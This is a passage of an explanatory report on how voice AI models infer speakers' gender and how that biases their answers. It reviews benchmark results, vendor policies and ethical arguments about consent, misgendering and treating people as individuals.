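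Accent can change the size and even the direction of the gap between women and men, so an average over all accents can hide such differences. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) scored the helpfulness of models' answers to speakers with different accents. Women with Eastern European accents received the least helpful answers, averaging 3.15, while answers to men with the same accent averaged 0.38 higher. Among speakers with US or southern British accents, women received more helpful answers than men. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) measured how closely each answer matched the request and found that results differed between models. OmniVinci did slightly better for men in five of six accents. LFMAudio2-1.5B did better for Eastern European women than for Eastern European men (0.77 versus 0.65).

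### When the topic and the voice disagree

Liu and colleagues also did the reverse of the experiments above, changing the words while keeping the voice the same. A language model wrote first-person passages about occupations and activities that people associate with men, with women, or with neither, and a human rater confirmed that no word gave away the speaker's gender. A synthesiser read each passage in one male and one female voice, in English, Spanish and Mandarin, which made 180 clips. The researchers asked five models whether the speaker sounded like a man or a woman. The table shows how often the models' answers contradicted the voice. The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of the answer "female" rise with each step from a masculine to a neutral to a feminine topic.

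| Model | Topic fits voice | Neutral topic | Clash, English | Clash, Spanish | Clash, Mandarin | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio (OpenAI) | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% | 24.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% | 1.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 3.4 |

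The topic influenced every model, though not in every language. Kimi-Audio followed the voice every time in English and Spanish, so the researchers' claim that every model decides from the content is too strong. Each result for clips where the voice and the topic clash is based on only about 20 clips, so the odds ratios, which pool the languages, are more reliable.

A model that ignored the voice and relied on the topic alone would also have low error rates in the first column, where the two agree. Those rates therefore don't support Liu and colleagues' inference that the models can detect gender from the voice but the topic overrides it. The neutral topics are a better test of what the models detect. Gemini's error rate on them was 3%, so it could evidently detect gender from the voice, and the topic still overrode it. GLM-4-Voice's error rate was 48%, close to guessing, so it probably detected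 very little.

The same thing happened when the models had to summarise a passage using "he" or "she". The share of gpt-audio's summaries that used "she" was 8% for masculine topics, 22% for neutral ones and 52% for feminine ones. In a meeting summary, this kind of error would misgender someone in front of their colleagues. Checking the assistant's own voice would not reveal the error, because each of the five models replies in a fixed voice, whoever is speaking.

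The researchers' main measure is the odds ratio, which shows how much the judgement changes with the topic when the voice stays the same. They could have ranked the models by accuracy, since the synthetic voices have an intended gender, and the error rates in the table are based on it. But ranking by accuracy would treat the voice as proof of a person's gender, which Liu and colleagues regard as a harmful assumption that has hurt transgender and non-binary people. A speaker's gender does not change when they switch topic from cars to nurseries, so testing whether the judgement changes is fair to every speaker and doesn't require deciding which judgement is correct.

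Their further claim that the topic carries no information about anyone's gender is statistically too strong, because they picked the topics from occupations with lopsided gender ratios. But the voice is usually a much stronger cue. Suppose that nine in ten people who talk about working in a nursery are women, and that a voice indicates gender correctly 99 times in 100. For a male-sounding voice on that topic, the odds that the speaker is a woman are 9/1 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. In English, gpt-audio answered "female" for every clip of a male-sounding voice on that topic.

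### Does anyone benefit?

None of the four studies measured whether people were happier with answers that varied by gender. Choi and colleagues looked for a benefit in questions about biology, forms of address and sports rules, but their models hardly used the voice there. *MERaLiON-GR* (2026) reports that an audio language model answered gender-related questions about the speaker much better when it received the output of a purpose-built gender classifier along with the recording. That gain is to be expected, since the model had been given the speaker's gender, and the experiment does not show any improvement on requests that users commonly make.

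Holtermann and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, and 43.6% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred traits such as gender and ethnicity to shape its answers. However, 34% said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 43% chose the strongest objection to the inference, compared with 8% of daily users. People's stated intentions are a poor guide to what they later do, and the question combined gender with ethnicity, so the figures are weak evidence of attitudes to gender inference alone.

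### What benchmarks reward and developers restrict

Researchers who build and compare speech models mostly treat gender recognition as a skill. *SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes it among nine tasks for speech in Southeast Asian languages, with 13,599 clips and two permitted labels, male and female. With the prompt in English, Qwen3-Omni scored 95.8 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash 92.5 and GPT-4o 59.4. In *AudioMarathon* (2025), the model hears a clip and must answer "Is this a male or female voice?" with "a" or "b". *RSA-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can still isolate the speaker's "biological features" in a noisy place. Developers advertise the results, as in *Ti-Audio* (2026), which reports 99.6% for a Tibetan speech model.

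A model that declines to answer loses points in such tests. When asked in *SEA-SpeechBench* whether two clips came from the same speaker, GPT-4o had the lowest score of all the models, 14.5. Liao and colleagues found that it had refused 89.5% of the questions and answered all the others correctly. They suspect a safety policy against identifying speakers, but do not say whether refusals also explain GPT-4o's low score for gender. Holtermann and colleagues argue that such benchmarks lead developers towards gender detection, and so towards the discrimination measured in their own study. The first claim is easier to accept than the second, because Qwen3-Omni recognises gender better than any other model in *SEA-SpeechBench*, yet in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* its answers varied least with the speaker's accent and gender. That study measured relevance and length, so stereotypes could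 still differ, but accurate recognition does not have to make a model's answers less stable.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of inference about a speaker. "Ungrounded inference" means concluding something that the audio alone cannot establish, such as the speaker's intelligence, occupation, personality or gender identity. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for these inferences. "Sensitive trait attribution" covers traits that the audio could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality. For these, the model was meant to give a hedged answer, for example that the speaker sounds British. In OpenAI's tests, the share of correct responses across both kinds rose from 60% in an early version of the model to 84% in the released one.

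The rule leaves a gap, because whether a voice sounds male is a separate question from the speaker's gender identity. GPT-4o Audio refused to name the speaker's gender for Holtermann and colleagues, while gpt-audio, the OpenAI model tested by Liu and colleagues, gave a usable answer for 169 of 180 clips. Differences in wording or version may explain this. The rule also covers only the model's statements about a speaker, not how it uses the voice. In the Holtermann study, GPT-4o Audio still chose between "lawyer" and "legal assistant" often enough to be scored, and its choices shifted slightly with the speaker's gender. OpenAI had tested the model with a varied set of human voices and found that its safety behaviour did not vary, but those tests covered general knowledge, common sense and refusals, so they would not have detected stereotyped descriptions.

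In July 2026 OpenAI made two new models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, the default voices of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists speaker identification and sensitive traits among the subjects examined by its red teamers, people who try to provoke bad behaviour. It gives no figures for either, does not state how the models should respond when asked to infer a trait, and does not compare answers to men and women. When Holtermann and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to name speakers' gender, it was correct for 99% of them, so Google did not block the question in that model, at least for developers who use it directly. GPT-4o Audio was the only one of the eight models they tested that consistently declined to answer.

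### From test models to products

All these experiments isolate the effect of the voice well, because the words stay the same and only the speaker changes. Holtermann and colleagues acknowledge that this control makes the tests less realistic. In their tests, the model receives a recording and a written question about "the person speaking". In real use, the speaker makes the request, the conversation continues for several turns, and the words differ from person to person. The product may also have instructions from its developer, a memory of earlier conversations, and filters on its output. Any of these could weaken the effect or produce it in another way, as a remembered name might.

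The studies are also a limited guide to today's assistants, because speech models change quickly. Holtermann and colleagues tested models available in November 2025, and the Google and OpenAI models in the other studies are of the same generation or older. In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 and a live translation model, described in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* compares GPT-Realtime-2 with newer voice models from Google and xAI. None of the four studies covers these models or GPT-Live. It is hard to guess whether bias is increasing or decreasing. Bias was strongest in the larger models that Holtermann and colleagues tested, but Qwen3-Omni, newer than most of them, was the most stable model in the accent tests.

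Another limitation is that Choi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used only synthetic voices, which were clean and clearly male or female. OpenAI warns in its 2026 card that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real users, whose requests are more ambiguous and whose conversations are longer. Real voices also overlap more in pitch, and no study here included speakers identified as transgender or non-binary. Little is therefore known about how assistants respond to a voice that does not clearly sound male or female.

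## May a machine assign someone a gender from how they sound?

Critics of software that assigns gender usually argue from self-determination, the principle that each person has the final say about their own gender. In premises, the argument is:

1. A person's gender is what that person declares it to be.
2. A voice is unreliable evidence of what its owner would declare.
3. The errors fall mostly on particular groups, such as transgender people, children and people with voice disorders.
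4. Misgendering people, that is, treating them as a gender that is not theirs, harms them.
5. Therefore a system should not assign anyone a gender from their voice.

The strong version of the conclusion forbids a system from inferring gender from the voice at all, while the weak version only forbids it from letting that inference override what the person has said about their gender.

### Who settles a person's gender

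*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) is the best-known defence of the first premise. Transgender people's gender differs from the one others assigned them at birth, and Keyes concludes from this that self-knowledge, not assignment by others, defines gender. A classifier can only assign gender, so Keyes calls a trans-inclusive system that decides people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms".

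The premise can mean two things. It may mean that a person's declaration is the fact a system tries to predict. A voice could then still be good evidence, just as an accent can be good evidence of where someone would say they grew up. The case against inference would depend on how often the prediction fails and how much harm the failures do. Or the premise may mean that only the person has the authority to settle what their gender is. A system then does wrong by assigning a gender even when it gets the answer right, and the argument doesn't need premises 2 to 4. Keyes takes this second view, and concedes that researchers who included transgender people in the data for face classifiers succeeded in a strict sense, but objects that the systems still assigned gender from outside.

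Some people reject premise 1 on either reading, for instance because they think gender follows from anatomy. Translation depends only on a narrower claim. When a woman says "I was born in Rome", a faithful translator writes what she would say about herself in Italian. Someone who denies that declarations determine gender can still accept this, because it concerns only what the speaker means to say.

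*Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* took a similar approach. It labelled TED speakers by the pronouns in their online biographies, as a sign of which forms each speaker accepts, and warned that these forms do not map directly onto gender identity. Someone who uses "they" in English may want *nata*, *nato* or a rephrasing in Italian. The paper left the few speakers who use "they" out of its training data, partly because the human translations did not use neutral forms.

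A system also cannot follow a person's declaration until the person has made one. A first-time user of an app has declared nothing, and premise 1 does not cover what the app should write until they do.

### Whose voices mislead a classifier

For most speakers the second premise is false. Netzorg, Cote and colleagues (2024), in *Speech After Gender*, trained two gender classifiers on a standard collection of English recordings. The classifiers were right for 99.1% and 97.0% of the test clips. *Streaming Speaker Change Detection and Gender Classification for Transducer-Based Multi-Talker Speech Translation* (2025) describes another classifier, built into a translation system, that gave the right gender for 98.9% of the words and punctuation marks in the output.

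Averages like these can hide complete failure on a small group. Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism*, cite an estimate of 1.4 million transgender Americans, about 0.6% of adults (the paper prints 0.06%, which does not match that count). A system that misclassified all of them and nobody else would still be right for 99.4% of adults.

Netzorg and colleagues tested their classifiers on three trans-feminine voice teachers. Each teacher read six sentences in up to 27 voices, combining low, medium and high settings of pitch, resonance and "weight", a buzzy quality that depends on the vocal folds. The classifiers scored voices from 0 (female) to 1 (male). Each teacher's scores covered almost the whole scale, so the same person could be classified as either gender. Scores averaged 0.61 when both pitch and resonance were low, and 0.32 or 0.25, depending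 on the classifier, when both were high. The teachers were experts who changed their voices on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often software misreads transgender women in ordinary conversation. Some errors are likely, however, because feminising hormones do not change the voice, and transgender women who want a higher or brighter voice need training or surgery.

Testosterone lowers the voice, but pitch is a poor guide to how transmasculine people regard their own voices. Wong (2026), in *TMASC*, describes a questionnaire that 196 transmasculine people answered in 2017, 66 of whom also sent recordings. Most of the speakers considered their voices in between male and female, and those who chose "somewhat male" had a lower average pitch than those who chose "very male". The speakers' average pitch also depended on the software used to measure it. Praat put it at 151 Hz, the dividing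 line between men's and women's reading voices calculated earlier from Australian data, while REAPER put it at 119 Hz, well within the usual male range. Participants recorded themselves on their own phones and computers, and Praat's highest reading, 489 Hz, is probably an error. A classifier that relied on pitch could label many of these speakers male or female depending on which program measured it.

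Even a perfect measurement of the voice would leave some people's gender unknown. The linguist Lal Zimman followed transmasculine speakers through their first one to two years on testosterone. Their bodies changed in similar ways, but some identified as men and others as neither men nor women. *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) cites research in which the pitch and formants of non-binary speakers fell between those of cisgender men and women, whose gender matches the one assigned at birth. A classifier with only two labels cannot correctly classify a non-binary speaker. Research on transmasculine and non-binary speakers is also limited. Rosi and McGettigan list only five studies that examined them, but 14 that compared the sound of transgender and cisgender women's voices.

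The best-known error rate for transgender people comes from face analysis. According to CU Boulder's *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019), commercial services misclassified transgender people's faces more than a third of the time, and none could classify non-binary people. The rate for voices could be higher or lower, because hormones, surgery and training affect the face and the voice differently.

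Children's voices are a problem for gender classifiers because women and children both speak at a high pitch. The nearest measurement comes from autism research, where software separates an examiner's speech from a child's. In *Prosodic signatures of ASD severity and developmental delay in preschoolers*, a classifier trained on men and children recognised only 32.6% of women's speech as adult. The test involved only three women, and it is indirect evidence about gender because it sorted voices by age. The result suggests that a gender classifier trained only on adults would probably label many young boys female.

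Some illnesses can make a woman's voice sound like a man's. In Reinke's edema, a condition common among long-term smokers, the vocal folds swell and vibrate more slowly. Fucci and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Nayla Matar and others on Lebanese women with the condition. The women had complained that people on the telephone took them for men, and the listeners in the study often did the same. These women had no doubt about their gender and would presumably want feminine forms. The study tested human listeners, but a classifier trained on labels from such listeners would probably repeat their mistakes.

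The third premise is therefore right about error rates, since transgender speakers and women with Reinke's edema face a much higher risk of error than other people. But it is misleading about the number of errors, because cisgender people with healthy voices are so numerous that they may account for most of them, especially over a bad phone line. Keyes answers that errors which fall disproportionately on one population are discrimination, however small that population is.

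### How much harm misgendering does

Keyes cites studies in which people who had been misgendered by other people expected more rejection, had lower self-esteem and felt more stigmatised. Hamidi and colleagues cite a survey of transgender Americans in which 41% of all respondents had attempted suicide, compared with 56% of those whose coworkers regularly misgendered them. Coworkers who misgender someone probably mistreat them in other ways too, so the survey cannot show how much of the difference is due to misgendering.

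Most of the evidence about machines concerns how people expect to feel. Hamidi and colleagues interviewed 13 transgender people by phone, three of whom worked in technology, and asked them to imagine software getting their gender wrong. Seven thought this would be worse than a mistake by a person, three thought it would be the same, and three thought it would be better. Some of the seven said that a computer's judgment seems objective, or that they may not be able to correct a machine as they could a person. One who preferred a machine's mistake said she would conclude that the machine was stupid. None of the 13 would have welcomed the mistake. Two interviewees whom strangers usually gender correctly in person said that people had misgendered them on the phone or in voice chat, where listeners could only hear them.

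Speakers who cannot read a translation cannot correct it. A wrong gendered ending could also reveal to a stranger that the speaker is transgender, and interviewees feared that people exposed this way could lose their jobs or their safety. The same mistake is usually less dangerous for a cisgender woman, but *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* cites research linking such bias to lower self-esteem. So premise 4 also counts against systems that ignore the voice and write masculine forms for everyone.

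### From academic criticism to a campaign

Automatic gender recognition, software that assigns a gender from a face, a voice or other bodily data, first drew criticism for its use on faces. Keyes read 58 research papers on facial gender recognition published between 1995 and 2017 to see how researchers defined gender. About 95% treated it as having two categories, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as a matter of the body. In one paper, the researchers guessed that a picture their program had labelled female showed a man in a wig. Keyes also examined 12 studies that used such software to analyse people, mostly on social networks, and none mentioned any limitation in how the software defined gender.

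Keyes was mostly concerned with uses in public places. Engineers had proposed alarms that would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a toilet, and billboards that would show cars to men and dresses to women. The alarms could lead to confrontations with security staff or the police, who already have a record of violence against transgender people. Well-meant uses can also exclude people. For International Women's Day in 2019, some Berlin ticket machines used facial gender recognition to give women a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. A woman the camera classified as a man would have had to pay the full fare.

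Only some of this criticism applies to voice systems. They are unlikely to control access to toilets, but they can address a caller as "sir" or choose which advertisement to play. Hamidi and colleagues included audio in their definition of automatic gender recognition, though the scenarios they described came from marketing, security and robotics.

The linguist Zimman (2017) argued in *Gender as stylistic bricolage* that gender differences in the voice are elements of style that speakers combine in different ways, and are not fixed, even where anatomy affects them. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) cites Zimman when it criticises frameworks that sort people into genders by sound as biological essentialism, the view that the body determines gender. Along with the risk of error, this is the paper's main reason for labelling speakers by hand instead of with software.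 Zimman was writing about how people speak and hear one another, and the 2020 paper applies the argument to machines.

In 2021, while the European Union was preparing its AI Act, the campaign groups All Out and Access Now called for a ban on software meant to recognise gender or sexual orientation. The resulting law is narrower than they asked for. Access Now also objected to a Spotify patent on a method for recommending songs by estimating a listener's emotional state, gender, age and accent from speech. Spotify replied that it had never used the method in its products and had no plans to.

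### What vendors withdrew

In February 2020 Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in Cloud Vision, a service that developers use to tag images. It told developers that a person's gender cannot be inferred from appearance. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face service that estimated gender, age, emotion and several other attributes. According to The Root, Scheuerman, who led the CU Boulder study, had said that companies that responded to such criticism tended to drop gender labels instead of teaching their software about non-binary people.

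No large vendor seems to have announced a comparable withdrawal for voice. OpenAI came closest by having GPT-4o refuse to state a speaker's gender identity, but the model could still use the voice. In January 2025, less than three years after Microsoft's decision about faces, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft published their model that infers the speaker's gender from the audio, though in a research paper and not as a product. One reason the campaign against face labels had so little effect on speech technology may be that a translation model that writes *nata* has no separate gender label for the vendor to delete, whereas a face service that returns the word "female" does.

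### Replies to the argument

People also infer gender from voices, usually in less than a second, and few would blame a human interpreter for writing *nata* after hearing a woman speak. But human judgements are not a fixed standard. In a study that one of its researchers described in Scientific American, 105 listeners rated the gender of 24 speakers, and the wording of the rating scale could change their answers. Fucci and colleagues accept that people commonly infer gender from sound but do not think machines should do so by default. The comparison with an interpreter supports the weak conclusion better than unrestricted inference. A good interpreter who learns that a guess was wrong corrects it at once and does not repeat it, whereas a translation model may never be corrected and may make the same mistake for millions of people.

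A second reply is that a system which refuses to use the voice does not thereby stop assigning gender. If it has to choose between *nato* and *nata* and always writes *nato*, it has assigned everyone a masculine form. Take 1,000 speakers, half of them women, who each say one sentence that needs a gendered word. At the accuracy rates that Fucci and colleagues measured, the model that almost ignored the voice would use the wrong gender for about 477 of them, and the one that used the voice most would do so for about 146. (The models differ in other ways too, so the whole gap may not be due to the voice.)

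Some transgender men would be worse off with inference than with a masculine default. Suppose six of the 1,000 speakers are transgender, three of those use masculine forms, and the voice misleads the model about all three. Those three errors would have to count more than a hundred times as much as other speakers' errors to cancel the gain of 331. Three is probably too high, since testosterone lowers many transgender men's voices, but boys and men with high voices would add to the number who lose. The calculation is a strong reason to prefer inference to a masculine default, but it does not compare inference with asking the speaker or rephrasing the sentence, either of which might misgender fewer people than inference or the default. It also will not persuade someone who, like Keyes, thinks that only the person has the authority to decide.

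Choosing a grammatical ending in Italian also does not commit a system to any view of the speaker's identity. This partly answers the charge that every translation model classifies people. But Italian readers do take *nato* to mean that the speaker is a man, so a wrong ending still misgenders someone, whatever the system's developers intended.

Liu and colleagues start from nearly the opposite premise to Keyes. They hold that a faithful speech system should treat speakers as who they sound like, not as the kind of person who usually talks about their topic. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues compare the voice with stereotypes about the topic, and the voice is the better evidence, while Keyes compares outside evidence of any kind with the person's own word. A system could rely first on the person's own word, then on the voice, and never on the topic.

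### Never infer, or never override

The conclusion that machines should never infer gender follows only if inference is wrong in itself, because errors and harms alone cannot rule out a case where inferring would do less harm than the alternatives. Even then, it needs an exception for consent. *Voice Passing* (Doukhan and colleagues, 2023) describes software that rates how feminine a voice sounds on a continuous scale, for transgender people who are changing their voices and for their therapists. The scale is based on 57 listeners' ratings of 41 French speakers, both cisgender and transgender. Users ask for the estimate, and it describes how others hear them, not their gender. Keyes's own objection is to defining someone's gender "non-consensually", which leaves room for a tool like this. Hamidi and colleagues also stop short of calling for abolition. They recommend that designers leave gender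 out where it is unnecessary, tell users whether and how a system will assign them a gender, let them decline, and let them state their own gender and change it later.

The weak conclusion, that a person's own declaration should override the classifier, holds whether declarations constitute a person's gender or are only the best evidence of it, since the person knows the answer and even a 99% accurate classifier is sometimes wrong. Bansal and colleagues apply this rule in their design, which infers the form from the voice in an "Auto" mode but lets the user choose masculine or feminine instead. The rule doesn't cover the many users who never change the setting. For them, the case for inferring depends on the numbers above and on how easily they can discover and correct a wrong guess.

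Developers can also break the weak rule unintentionally. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* tested a model that received the speaker's gender as a tag along with the audio, deliberately giving it the wrong tag to imitate a person whose declared gender and voice differ. The model followed the tag for only 38% to 56% of the checkable words, so the voice often overrode it. Using two separate models, one fine-tuned on women's speech and one on men's, worked better. Their output used the requested forms for 94% of the words when a woman's voice came with a request for masculine forms, but for only 60% to 65% when a man's voice came with a request for feminine forms. A transgender woman with a low voice who asked such a system for feminine forms would probably still have received masculine ones more than a third of the time. An ordinary test would not have revealed this,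 because the TED recordings include almost no speakers whose voice and declared gender conflict.

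## Is it wrong to judge people by a trait their voice reveals?

Much of the case against inferring gender from the voice depends on errors, which should become rarer as classifiers improve. A broader objection, to using a bodily trait to decide how to treat a person, would apply even to a system that never misgendered anyone. Fucci and colleagues had this objection in mind when they appealed to "established ethical principles", but they cite no code or declaration for them. Three international texts from 2021 are the obvious candidates.

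### Where the principles are written

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its General Conference adopted in November 2021, covers all kinds of AI, and states apply it voluntarily. Nothing in the Recommendation forbids inferring gender. UNESCO asks states to secure sensitive data "which, if disclosed, may cause exceptional damage, injury or hardship to individuals", including biometric data and data about a person's gender, but this provision concerns security and disclosure. The voice comes up only in a paragraph on culture, where UNESCO encourages states to examine how automated translation and voice assistants affect human language.

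Some of UNESCO's other principles could support gender inference. UNESCO asks developers to consider the specific needs of girls and women, and asks states to "proactively redress" gender stereotyping in AI systems. A translation model that writes masculine forms for most women arguably violates both principles, and inferring the speaker's gender from the voice is one remedy. But UNESCO's proportionality test also says AI must not "exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims", and a system that could ask for the information it needs would have trouble passing that test.

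The *Guidelines on Facial Recognition* (2021) from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, come closer to a rule against inferring gender. Under the guidelines, states should prohibit software that analyses faces "for the sole purpose of determining" a person's sex, age, race or ethnic origin, skin colour, beliefs, health or social condition, "unless appropriate safeguards are provided for by law" to prevent discrimination. A stricter earlier draft said "never", with an exception for medical research. The final text gives medical research only as one example of a use that the law could allow.

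The guidelines cover faces, not voices. Even if they covered voices, the words "sole purpose" would probably exempt a translation model, which picks up the speaker's gender while translating. The Council of Europe was firmer about software that supposedly reads personality, feelings or mental health from a face. It wants states to prohibit any link between such software and hiring, insurance or education, with no exception for safeguards.

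The EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) is the only one of the three that names both voice and gender, though in separate recommendations. The EDPB is the board of Europe's national data protection authorities, and the EDPS supervises how the EU's own institutions handle data. They were commenting on the first draft of the EU's AI Act. They call for a general ban on the "automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces", including faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice. This ban would not cover a private phone call, which does not take place in such a space. They also recommend a ban on systems that use biometrics to sort people "into clusters according to ethnicity, gender, as well as political or sexual orientation". This second ban would apply to companies as well as public authorities, wherever they use the system.

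The second paragraph mentions only one biometric method, face recognition, as an example. But the first paragraph lists the voice among "biometric or behavioral signals", so the second ban would presumably cover a classifier that estimates gender from speech. It might not cover a translation model that does not assign people to named groups. The second ban was advice to lawmakers, who enacted a narrower one. The list of forbidden inferences in the enacted ban does not include gender, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* shows.

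Principles such as dignity, non-discrimination and informed consent are well established, but there is no well-established rule against inferring gender from the voice. Someone who thinks such inference is wrong has to argue from those principles.

### Three cases

Three systems are useful for testing the arguments. The first is the translation app that uses a woman's voice to choose between *nato* and *nata*. The second is call-centre software that estimates each caller's gender in the first few seconds and sends women and men to different teams, because they tend to ring about different problems. The third is a hiring tool that scores recorded interview answers and has learned from past hiring decisions to give male-sounding voices slightly higher scores.

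The translation app, the call centre and the hiring tool all infer gender from the voice. The app needs no further inference, because Italian grammar then determines the ending for anyone who uses masculine or feminine forms. The call centre also uses gender to predict what the caller wants, and the hiring tool uses it to predict how good the applicant is. A perfectly accurate gender classifier would eliminate mistakes about gender, but not mistakes in predicting other things from it.

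The table shows which arguments condemn which system.

| Case | Consent | Individual treatment | Unchosen traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation app | Only if users are not told or cannot switch it off | Only if it overrides what the speaker has stated | No, and a masculine default does worse |
| Call centre | Yes | Yes, because callers could say what they want | Yes, if some callers get worse service |
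| Hiring tool | Yes, even if applicants agreed | Yes as described, but not every tool that uses gender | Yes |

### Consent

People who speak to a service reveal their gender to it whether or not they want to. An argument from consent starts there:

1. A service needs a person's consent to estimate their gender from their voice.
2. Consent is valid only if the person knows what they are agreeing to and can refuse without losing the service.
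3. Nobody can use a voice service without speaking, and speaking discloses the trait.
4. So using the service is not consent to the estimate.
5. So a service that makes the estimate without asking wrongs its users.

The Council of Europe applies something like premise 2 to faces. It says private companies need consent that is explicit, specific, free and informed, and that walking past a camera does not count as consent. Companies should also offer an alternative, such as a password or a badge. If the alternative is much slower or more complicated than facial recognition, the choice is not genuine. Consent to one purpose does not extend to an incompatible one.

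This reasoning applies to the voice at least as well as to the face. A visitor can show a badge instead of their face, but a phone caller can only press keys or hang up. Premise 3 has exceptions, since many services also accept typing, but typing is not a real alternative for someone who is driving or who cannot read or type easily.

Premise 1 is more doubtful. A company might reply that its software uses the estimate briefly and then deletes it, and that every human listener makes the same estimate without asking permission. If making the estimate always required consent, people would act wrongly whenever they answered the phone and guessed a caller's gender without asking.

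Deleting the gender estimate is only a partial defence. It protects privacy, because the company cannot leak the estimate or use it again later. But even if the call centre deletes everything a second after transferring the call, the software will still have assigned the caller to a queue based on gender.

The comparison with human listeners is harder to answer. People accept being heard, because listeners cannot help hearing, but they do not accept every use of what a listener hears. A receptionist who put women in a separate queue without telling them would owe them an explanation. This is a better reply than that of the EDPB and EDPS, which argue that a machine's prediction differs from a human judgement because a person who judges bears "full responsibility for the consequences". Their argument is a reason to make somebody answerable for the machine, and UNESCO asks states to ensure that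 a person or legal entity always is. Once a company accepts that responsibility, the difference mostly disappears.

Premise 1 should therefore be narrower. A service needs consent when it uses the estimate in a way that the person would not expect from what they asked for. The translation app then has a good defence. A woman who asks for her sentence in Italian has asked for a translation that requires a gender, and she would expect a human interpreter to use *nata*. Her request is much closer to consent than a caller's silence is, though it is not the explicit consent that the Council of Europe requires companies to obtain for facial recognition.

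The app's weak point is that many users probably don't know their voice affects the grammar. The developers may not know either, in which case they can't ask permission. Once developers have tested for the effect, a notice and a setting that lets users choose their own forms would answer most of the objection.

The call centre fails even the narrower test. Someone ringing about a bill does not expect the company to sort callers by gender, and a recorded message that "calls may be monitored for training" describes a different purpose. The company could ask for permission, but asking callers what they need would take no longer and would make estimating their gender pointless.

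Even if every applicant signs a consent form for the hiring tool, their consent is not free, because those who refuse may lose the job. The Council of Europe holds that public authorities should not, as a rule, rely on consent for facial recognition, because they have so much more power than the people they deal with. It does not extend this to private employers, but the imbalance is similar. Still, lack of consent does not seem to be the tool's main fault. Scoring an applicant lower for sounding like a woman would still seem unfair even if she had three other offers and freely agreed to the tool's use.

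### Individual treatment

*Differences That Make a Difference* (Hinsch, 2022) describes a well-qualified and ambitious young woman who applies for a job. She has never considered giving up work to raise children or support a spouse, but the employer marks her down because it expects women to do so more often than men. She might object that she should not be judged by her group.

Her complaint assumes that people have a claim to be treated as individuals, and that judging them by the average of their group denies them that. If both assumptions are true, the employer wrongs her even if the average is accurate. The wrong would be the same whether the employer learned her gender from a form or from her voice. An employer that removes names from applications to avoid this problem would bring it back by letting software analyze recorded answers.

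The usual objection is that every prediction relies on generalising about groups, so nobody could treat people as individuals if that meant never generalising about them. A recruiter who trusts a good degree relies on how other people with good degrees have performed. Even a glowing reference is useful only because people with such references usually turn out well. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes profiling, the use of visible characteristics such as gender or age to predict invisible ones such as ambition, as a universal feature of human thought. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended many uses of group generalisations in law and public policy in 2003.

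The philosophers who defend treating people as individuals accept this and define the requirement differently. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, states that it does not require avoiding generalisation. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defined it as a requirement about evidence. On his definition, one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment takes account of "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available" (quoted in full in Munch and Knudsen, *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*). The employer in Hinsch's example fails this requirement if it could easily have learned about the applicant's plans but did not.

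Eidelson objects that this turns a complaint about disrespect into a general demand to be careful with evidence. A doctor who overlooks a blood test also neglects available information, but the patient would not usually say that the doctor failed to see them as an individual. *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson's article about race in American constitutional law, argues that individuality matters because people shape their own lives. On this view, treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to evidence of their "self-defining choices" where it is relevant and reasonably available. Eidelson compares ignoring those choices to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials. The same wrong can occur outside race and gender, for example when an employer rejects a job applicant with a criminal record despite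 obvious evidence of rehabilitation.

Munch and Knudsen think that Eidelson's account is also slightly wrong, because wrongly locking someone up violates their autonomy but does not obviously ignore their individuality. They propose that the requirement to treat people as individuals concerns agency, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions from which people act. In their main example, Parker, an admissions officer, discards the application of a student named Muhammad after inferring from the name that the student belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. On their account, categories such as "woman" or "Black person" have no intentions of their own, so judging someone by such a category, without also considering evidence of what that person believes and intends, ignores their individuality.

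On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, a translation app that uses the voice does better than one that writes *nato* for everybody, because the second app ignores relevant information. On Eidelson's account, an app that ignores the voice would be inaccurate but not disrespectful, since the length of someone's vocal folds doesn't reflect their choices. An app that ignores what a speaker has stated about their gender is wrong on both accounts. Whether or not people choose their gender, they do choose what to say about it, and no other evidence is as good. The 2020 translation model that often followed the voice when a tag specified a different gender would fail on either account.

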